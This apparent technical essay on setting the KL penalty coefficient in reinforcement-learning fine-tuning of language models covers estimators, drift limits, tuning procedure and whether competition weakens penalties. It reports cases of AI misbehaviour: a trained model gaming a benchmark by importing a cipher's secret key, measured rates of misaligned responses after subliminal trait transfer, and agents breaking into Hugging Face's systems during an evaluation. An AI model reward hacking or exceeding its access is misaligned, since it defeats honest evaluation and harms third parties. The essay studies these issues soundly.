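This estimate is never negative. For the partly shifted policy in the three-response example from the first section, the log-ratios are −1.10, −0.41 and 1.79, and the DeepSeekMath estimates are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.96. Weighted by the policy's probabilities (0.2, 0.2 and 0.6), both sets average to the exact divergence, 0.774 nats.

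The two estimators can give very different values on a rare sample. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 60% and the policy has reduced it to 0.01%. If the policy produces that token, the log-ratio is −8.7, while the DeepSeekMath estimate is about 5,990. At β = 0.001, this one token would add a penalty of about 6, several times the usual reward for a right answer.

An estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. When the penalty is part of the loss, the program differentiates the estimate while treating the sampled tokens as fixed. If the estimate is the log-ratio, the gradient averages to zero when the samples come from the current policy, so the penalty has no systematic effect. For a single token choice, the DeepSeekMath estimator gives the gradient of the forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), instead of the usual KL(π ‖ π_ref). The same β can allow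 very different success rates under these two divergences, as shown in the section on forgetting.

DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the KL estimate by multiplying it by the ratio of the sample's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Hugging Face describes the result as unbiased, and its TRL library now uses it by default. The correction matters even when the two policies are identical and the ratio equals 1, because the ratio changes with the weights and so contributes to the gradient. A developer who upgrades TRL without changing β may therefore be training with a different penalty.

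The equation in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) applies the estimator to the probability of the complete response, whereas the one in *DeepSeekMath* applies it to the probability of each token. Suppose every token in a 1,000-token response is about 1% less likely under the policy than under the reference. Applying the estimator to each token and adding the results gives 0.05 nats. The whole response is about 22,000 times less likely under the policy, so applying the estimator once gives about 22,000 nats. Both versions have the same average over many responses, but the whole-response version depends on rare, enormous values. The DeepSeek-V3 equation may be shorthand for code that works token by token, in which case copying it literally would be a mistake.

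The meaning of β varies between papers. In GLM-5's settings, β = 2 is the limit on numerical mismatch, not the strength of a KL penalty. A*-PO has two KL coefficients, 0.5 for estimating the best attainable value from the reference model's responses and 0.001 for training the policy. If a paper reported only "β" for such a method, a reader could mistake one coefficient for the other and be off by a factor of 500.

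### Limits measured from the sampling policy

Many agent recipes that drop the KL penalty still limit the difference between the policy being trained and the policy that generated the samples. An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, so developers often generate samples and update the model in parallel on separate machines. As a result, the samples can come from a slightly older version of the model. The generation software and the training software may also assign different probabilities to the same text, even with the same weights.

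Ivison and colleagues used DPPO, a variant of GRPO that ignores a sampled token if its probability in training differs too much from its probability when it was generated. The comparison treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, the sampled token and anything else. They set the limit at a difference of 0.1. GLM-5's reasoning stage used IcePop, which compares the probabilities that the training software and the generating software give a token at the same weights, and ignores the token if one is more than twice the other. Ordinary clipping then limits how much the predictions change as the weights are updated.

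The two rules can disagree about the same token.

| Probability in training | Probability at generation | DPPO, limit 0.1 | IcePop, limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | Ignored | Ignored |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | Ignored | Kept |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | Kept | Ignored |

Neither rule limits the total distance from the starting model. Suppose training raises a token's probability from 1% to 99% over ten rounds, by 0.098 each time, with fresh samples every round. Each change stays within the DPPO limit, but the divergence from the original model at that position reaches 4.5 nats. Ivison and colleagues trained for 500 steps. A KL penalty toward the original model would resist such drift more strongly as it accumulated.

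The limits and the penalty therefore serve different purposes, and a recipe can use both. The original IcePop included a KL term, which GLM-5's developers removed. DeepSeek-V3.2 combined a KL penalty with a rule that excludes poor responses once the policy has moved too far from the one that generated them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* also distinguishes the frozen reference from the sampling policy in its equations.

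*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) provides evidence that penalising divergence from the sampling policy can prevent collapse. Its controlled experiments train small models from scratch, so there is no useful starting model to serve as a reference. The researchers therefore gave GRPO a penalty of β = 0.04 toward the policy that had generated each batch. Without it, GRPO's error increased during training when the reward came only at the end of the task. DeepSeekMath used the same coefficient, but here the penalty stabilised repeated updates on the same batch rather than anchoring the model to its starting point, so the result doesn't show whether a fixed reference is useful.

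Other changes to the software can matter as much. Ivison and colleagues found that training runs often collapsed after 300 steps, and reduced the problem by computing the model's final layer at higher precision, sampling more responses per task and making the test environments more reliable. GLM-5's developers traced a severe loss of performance to an operation that could select different parts of the context when repeated, and fixed it by making the selection deterministic. A KL penalty would not have removed the cause of either problem.

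Without an anchor, developers need another way to notice or repair lost abilities. The 9-billion-parameter model trained by Ivison and colleagues improved from 72% to 93% on mathematics competition problems, although it was trained on terminal tasks. This is encouraging, but the model could use a terminal in the test, as it had in training, so the result doesn't cover abilities far from the training tasks. A light check also found two clear cases of reward hacking on a benchmark. In one, the model imported a cipher's secret key instead of breaking the cipher. Both attempts scored zero, but limiting the size of each update gives no particular protection against such behaviour.

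GLM-5's developers removed the KL penalty from reasoning training, then used the final training stage to recover capabilities the model had lost. In that stage, earlier checkpoints served as teachers on prompts from their own training sets, and the model received a reward of log(π_teacher/π) for each token it wrote. The average of this reward is the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher, so the reward pulled the model back toward its earlier versions. The forgetting experiments found that a penalty works best on old prompts like these.

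### How developers arrive at a value

The easiest choice is to keep a library's default. In Unsloth the default β is zero, so a user who never considers the penalty will train without one. The program then doesn't load a reference model, so it uses less memory and runs faster. The settings that Hugging Face's documentation suggests for several papers, including those on the GRPO variants 2-GRPO and LUSPO, omit β, so anyone who copies them gets the default.

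Documentation can also spread one recipe's value to others. Hugging Face recommends DeepSeek-R1's settings, including β = 0.001, for reproducing DeepSeekMath, mistakenly stating that DeepSeekMath does not specify its hyperparameters. DeepSeekMath reports β = 0.04. The documentation also suggests 0.001 for DeepSeek-V3.2, because that report gives no value. If many later projects use 0.001, they may have taken it from a common source rather than found it through separate tests.

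Sweeps provide better evidence, but each value tested needs its own training run. Ouyang and colleagues spaced their coefficients evenly on a logarithmic scale, which suits a quantity whose useful values can differ by factors of ten. They also found that the result depends strongly on other settings. Without the pretraining text, all runs of their smaller models diverged when the learning rate exceeded about 8 × 10⁻⁶. A developer who swept β at a learning rate just above that limit could have wrongly blamed the penalty for the failures.

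During a run, developers can watch the KL curve, which plots the measured divergence against training steps. A sudden spike may point to a numerical fault or a few extreme tokens, and steady growth with no gain in quality suggests that the policy is drifting needlessly. Developers can't identify the best β from the curve alone, because models can overoptimise at very different divergences. The KL value can also become undefined. Unsloth warns that this can happen when its option to ignore responses cut off at the length limit leaves no tokens to average.

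Many developers also choose among saved versions of the model by testing them. Ivison and colleagues evaluated each run every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint that scored highest on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of terminal tasks, partly because training on some datasets collapsed late in the run. Such selection works like early stopping and makes β = 0 less risky, since a late collapse wastes computing time but does not affect the released model. It also biases the score on the selection test upward. Their model gained 16 points on Terminal-Bench Lite and 9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which they had not used to pick the checkpoint. The 9-point gain is therefore the safer estimate of improvement, though the tests differ in difficulty, so selection accounts for an unknown share of the gap between the two gains.

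### A defensible procedure

A developer should improve the reward before tuning the penalty, because a better reward changes the best β and the penalty would need tuning again. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to inspect their tasks, and it flagged 76% as having tests too weak to ensure a correct solution. Repairing or removing the faulty tasks raised the trained model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite from 59.8% to 65.6%. Ono and colleagues, who used learned rewards, gained far more from retraining the reward model than from any β they tried.

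The next step is a short pilot run without a penalty, to measure the total drift per response and the reward gap between good and bad answers. These two numbers give a sensible range for β. If responses drift by 66 nats, as estimated earlier for the model of Jiao and colleagues, and the gap is 1, the penalty on that drift equals the whole gap at β = 0.015, a tenth of it at 0.0015 and a hundredth at 0.00015. Under GRPO, at a 50% success rate, the gap is 2, so these values of β double. If responses are ten times longer and drift at the same rate per token, the values fall by a factor of ten.

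The sweep should cover this range in steps of about a factor of three and include zero. Larger steps can miss the best value, as the sweep by Ono and colleagues may have done. The learning rate needs separate tuning for at least a few values of β. The best candidates should each be trained with several random seeds, because changing only the seed can change a score by more than a small penalty does.

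Large developers will want to run the sweep on a smaller model. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* describes tuning the pretraining learning rate and regularisation on small models and using a scaling rule to transfer them to large ones. β is unlikely to transfer as easily, because the best value varied so much between two small models on the same task, and because a larger model may write longer responses and start with a higher success rate. A small-model sweep can narrow the range, but the developer should still test two or three values at full size.

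The developer should then evaluate each run with something other than the training reward. If the reward is a learned model, the evaluation should use human ratings, or at least a different and stronger reward model. If the reward comes from checking answers, it should use new problems, with enough attempts per problem to reveal a loss of variety. It should also test unrelated abilities, because the penalty may protect them enough to justify slower progress on the task. The developer should compare runs at their best checkpoints as well as at the end, so that a late collapse does not determine the comparison. One set of tests should be used to choose the checkpoint and β, and another to produce the published score.

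If several values of β do equally well, the choice depends on the reward. With a learned reward, a larger β is safer because overshooting the best divergence does more harm than stopping short of it. Setting β to zero saves memory and loses little when the reward is an accurate answer check and responses are short. If tests show forgetting, the developer should add old prompts to training or compute a KL penalty on them before raising β for all prompts.

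During the full run, a developer can measure total drift by occasionally comparing the model with the original, since neither a moving reference nor a limit on the sampling policy reveals it. The evidence for these steps comes mostly from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so a developer training a much larger model should treat the chosen β as provisional and be ready to change it during the run. Anyone who publishes β should also report the reward scale, the rule for dividing by σ, the estimator, the response lengths and where the penalty is applied, so that other developers can work out how strong the penalty was.

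## Whether competition pushes developers toward weaker penalties

Competition could explain why so many recent recipes set β to 0.001 or zero, but there is little direct evidence for it. Developers who dropped the penalty mostly say they wanted faster improvement, more exploration or lower computing costs, and a laboratory with no rivals might want the same things. The change from learned rewards to checkable ones explains at least part of the trend.

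### The argument from competition

The argument that competition pushes developers toward weaker KL penalties has four premises. First, a strong penalty lowers capability that outsiders can measure. Second, customers and investors compare developers on that capability. Third, the penalty's benefits are harder to see, or go to people other than the developer. Fourth, no other safeguard protects as well with as little loss of capability. If all four hold, a developer that keeps a strong penalty is at a competitive disadvantage to one that drops it.

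A hypothetical example shows how a rival affects the developer's choice. Suppose that dropping the penalty improves a model enough to raise its developer's payoff by 1, but allows failures that lower the payoff by 2. Without a rival, the developer keeps the penalty. Now suppose that a rival has an equally good model, and that the developer with the better model gains customers worth 3 while the other loses the same amount. The table gives the developer's payoff.

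| | Rival keeps the penalty | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the penalty | 2 | −1 |
| Developer drops it | 4 | 1 |

Each developer does better by dropping the penalty, whatever its rival does, but if both drop it, each ends up with 1 instead of 2. Competition changes a developer's decision only if its loss from the failures would be between 1 and 4. Below 1, it would drop the penalty even without a rival, and above 4, it would keep the penalty even with one. A developer might therefore set β to zero under strong competitive pressure or under none.

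### Capability that outsiders can measure

The evidence that anchoring reduces capability is strongest for large coefficients. In the ablations on mathematics, β = 0.1 lowered scores by about five points and β = 0.001 by about half a point. *PrAg-PO* (2026), which also trains models on mathematics, similarly found that raising β to 0.04 in a long GRPO run delayed training collapse but substantially lowered accuracy.

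A small KL penalty sometimes doesn't reduce capability. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained an image generator on several rewards at once. A KL coefficient of 0.001 reduced early reward hacking and improved the final score on GenEval2, a test of how well images match their prompts, without lowering any individual reward at the end of training. In a pilot study, *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) trained a medical model partly on a teacher model's answers. The model still absorbed the teacher's knowledge with a coefficient of 0.001 in the loss, 0.01 in the reward, or both.

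Customers would struggle to notice a loss of half a point, since the scores Ivison and colleagues report on Terminal-Bench 2.1 have standard errors of up to 1.9 points. A small penalty could still matter more for models that write very long responses, because drift from the reference model adds up over the response. Lambert's team found that a small penalty lowered the reward in long terminal tasks, though he does not say by how much.

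A delay might matter more to a developer than a slightly lower score. Ackermann and colleagues say that the penalty slows training in practice, and *GLM-5* also gives speed as the reason for removing it. A slower run means a later launch or a larger computing bill. If rivals release models every few months, even a penalty that leaves the final score unchanged could put a developer behind for a while.

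### How developers present their models

Developers compete publicly on capability. *GLM-5* opens with a chart comparing the model with DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on eight benchmarks of reasoning, coding and agent tasks. Its developers also call the model the new leader among open-weight models, with a score of 50 on an index of ten evaluations, up from 42 for their previous model. On its launch page for Kimi K3 (2026), Moonshot AI presents a benchmark comparison and says Kimi models were the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months. The page leaves further training details to a later technical report, so customers could see the scores before learning anything about β.

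However, competing on capability doesn't always favour a weaker penalty, because some of these comparisons also reward qualities that anchoring can protect. *GLM-5* reports rankings from LMArena, where people vote on models' answers to their own requests. A model that had lost its fluency would probably do badly there. GLM-5's developers also credit part of their eight-point gain on the index to better results on knowledge and hallucination.

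### Benefits that a benchmark can miss

A model can score almost perfectly on its trained task and still have changed in harmful ways. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies how a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up that model's traits, even when the data seems unrelated to those traits. In one setting, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on supervised data with a KL penalty at several strengths and measured how often it gave misaligned responses.

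| Weight of the KL penalty | Misaligned responses | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |

A developer who looked only at task accuracy would choose no penalty and would miss the misaligned responses. The argument from competition depends on this kind of trade-off. However, the experiment didn't use reinforcement learning, and its penalty weights aren't comparable with β in the recipes discussed earlier.

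Other benefits of the penalty are obvious to the developer. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the penalty, and a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. The researchers knew that other groups recommended removing the penalty to improve performance, but kept it because their own runs failed without it. They suggest their type of problem may be unusual in this respect.

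*ReToolSQL* (2026) reports a similar result with a model that writes database queries. Without a penalty, the model's outputs quickly lost their variety and its accuracy levelled off. When the researchers set β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that, accuracy kept improving well past the point where the unpenalised run had stalled. A developer trying to catch up with a rival would also want this penalty, because it produced a better model.

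Developers also have commercial reasons to prevent forgetting and reward hacking, since customers notice when a new model is worse at something the old one did well. In *HyperCLOVA X THINK*, NAVER reports that training on human preferences slightly weakened the reasoning ability gained in the previous stage, so it mixed both kinds of training in each batch. The argument that competition pushes developers toward weaker penalties is more convincing for harms that customers don't notice, or that fall on people who never use the model.

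### Cheaper or better-targeted safeguards

A developer can drop the KL penalty without being less careful if another safeguard protects as well with less loss of capability. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* tests one such safeguard, corridor regularisation. It monitors the model's drift along a direction associated with the unwanted trait and penalises the drift only when it leaves a permitted band. Misaligned responses fell to 6.5% with no measurable loss of accuracy, whereas the KL penalty reduced them only to 9.9% and lowered accuracy by about nine points. Corridor regularisation requires developers to know which trait to monitor, while a KL penalty is cruder but also restrains changes that nobody anticipated.

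Gradient regularisation outperformed the KL penalty in the small models that Ackermann and colleagues trained. It doesn't require a list of unwanted traits, but it may not help when a reward is wrong over a wide range of responses.

Large developers often repair a model after reinforcement learning instead of keeping it close to its starting point throughout training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a stage in which NVIDIA trained one model, using its own responses, to imitate several specialised versions. In one mixture, four specialists made up 90% and the remaining 10% was a "self-anchor", which presumably keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then declined, so this stage needs careful monitoring.

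*GLM-5* describes a comparable final stage and the use of expert human answers as "stylistic and qualitative anchors" in general training. These methods preserve or shape particular abilities and styles. They don't obviously protect against an unwanted behaviour that the teachers share, and the developers don't compare the resulting loss of capability with that from a KL penalty. The premise that no substitute exists with only a small loss of capability is therefore doubtful for known problems but still plausible for unknown ones.

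### The reasons developers give

None of the developers whose reasons appear here or in the earlier sections names a rival as a reason for weakening the penalty. They give technical reasons instead, often based on their own experiments:

- NAVER says that initial experiments showed the penalty restricting exploration and adding substantial computing costs.
- The Skywork-OR1 team dropped it after their own comparison, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*. The survey also reports that the penalty limited the growth of response length in Open-Reasoner-Zero.
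- Ivison and colleagues built on a training library, open-instruct, for which Lambert gives a current β of 0.05. They chose zero after finding that a small penalty lowered the reward.
- The main experiments in *HuatuoGPT-3* follow the style of DAPO, which has no penalty.

The last case suggests that low values of β also spread through imitation. Once a successful recipe sets β to zero, later projects may copy it without testing the penalty or responding to any particular competitor. Competition might still contribute indirectly if developers copy the recipes behind the highest-scoring models.

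*GLM-5* gives the reason closest to competitive pressure, which is that the penalty was removed "to accelerate RL improvement". Rivals did influence other parts of the model's training, since its developers selected mathematics and science problems that their previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. But the developers mention no rival when they explain why they removed the penalty. They also seem to be continuing an earlier practice, since Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5, released in 2025, among the models trained without a penalty.

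Developers have reasons to speed up training even without competitors, because faster training saves money and lets researchers test more ideas. Competition adds pressure only if a rival's progress makes a developer accept a weaker penalty than it would otherwise choose. Ivison and colleagues, whose team includes researchers at the non-profit institute Ai2, dropped the penalty for a model whose data and code they released for others to build on. They had no obvious customers to lose, but they did compare their results with other groups' and claimed the best score among open models of the model's size.

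The lack of any mention of rivals in technical reports is only weak evidence against competitive pressure. These reports explain choices in technical terms, and a company has little reason to write that it accepted more risk to keep up with competitors. The closed developers with the most revenue at stake also seldom disclose β or why they chose it.

### Other explanations for weaker penalties

NAVER removed the KL penalty when training on verifiable rewards but used a β of 0.1 when training on a learned reward model, to keep the policy close to its starting checkpoint. NAVER says this relatively strong penalty prioritized stability over exploration. The usual technical argument, that a learned reward model is easier to exploit, can explain the difference. NAVER faced the same competitors in both stages, so competition alone isn't enough to explain it, but competition could have contributed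 if rivals' reasoning scores made NAVER particularly keen to improve in the first stage.

A verifiable reward can still be easy to exploit. Ivison and colleagues had a language model inspect their 14,601 original terminal tasks, and it found problems in all but 7.7% of them. Some had the weak tests described earlier, and 10.9% had the answer or the tests in the starting environment. A developer who assumed that such tasks were safe because a program graded them might weaken the penalty too far, even without pressure from rivals.

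The main source of instability has also changed. Lambert says his team saw no instability when training terminal agents with fewer than five turns, but increasing instability past ten. Developers responded by limiting drift from the policy that generated the samples. On this account, they dropped the KL penalty because it no longer addressed their most urgent problem.

It can also be unclear whether a developer has dropped the penalty. Lambert says that the Kimi K2 and K3 recipes have no KL penalty and no reference policy. Huang and colleagues say that the training objective for Kimi K1.5 and K2 uses reference resets, with a term that compares the policy with a regularly updated copy. The two accounts of K2 agree if Lambert means a fixed reference, but someone surveying industry practice could count Kimi as having either kept or dropped the penalty.

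### Safety commitments and competition more broadly

Competition has changed at least one prominent safety commitment. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic once pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the version that took effect in February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No developer is known to have openly made β depend on rivals' progress in this way.

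OpenAI's actions in 2026 show that a developer will sometimes accept delay despite strong competition. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Reuters later reported that the company had shelved a release planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

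A penalty that makes a seven-week training run 30% longer delays it by about two weeks, roughly the length of OpenAI's pause. But OpenAI paused after a serious incident that harmed another company and attracted public attention. A weak KL penalty rarely produces such a clear warning, so a developer might accept a pause after an incident but not the delay from a stronger penalty. Neither company's decision is evidence about the β it uses.

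### What would settle the question

To test whether competition weakens penalties, researchers would need developers to disclose, for each release, β, the total KL divergence from the original model, and the date they fixed the training settings. They could then compare those dates with rivals' launches. They would need the divergence as well as β because β's effect depends on reward scale and response length, and a developer already at zero can't lower it further. Without a penalty, total divergence can still rise, and a developer can still measure it on a fixed set of prompts.

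The competing explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Competition | Permitted drift rises after a rival's launch, even when the type of reward stays the same |
| Safer rewards | Permitted drift rises when a stage changes from a learned reward to a reliable check |
| A general wish for speed | Developers choose weak penalties whether or not rivals are close |
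| Imitation | Developers adopt the values in a successful recipe soon after its publication |

Researchers would have to compare training stages with similar tasks and response lengths, since longer answers raise total divergence even when the policy diverges no more per token. They would also need many releases, because launches by several large developers often cluster and some would follow a change in β by chance.

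Internal records could provide stronger evidence from fewer cases. If a developer's sweep showed that a larger β reduced harmful behaviour, and its staff chose a smaller one because a competitor was about to launch, that would show competitive pressure directly. If the smaller β also gave the best results on the developer's tests of safety and retained abilities, the developer would have had good reason to choose it even without a competitor.
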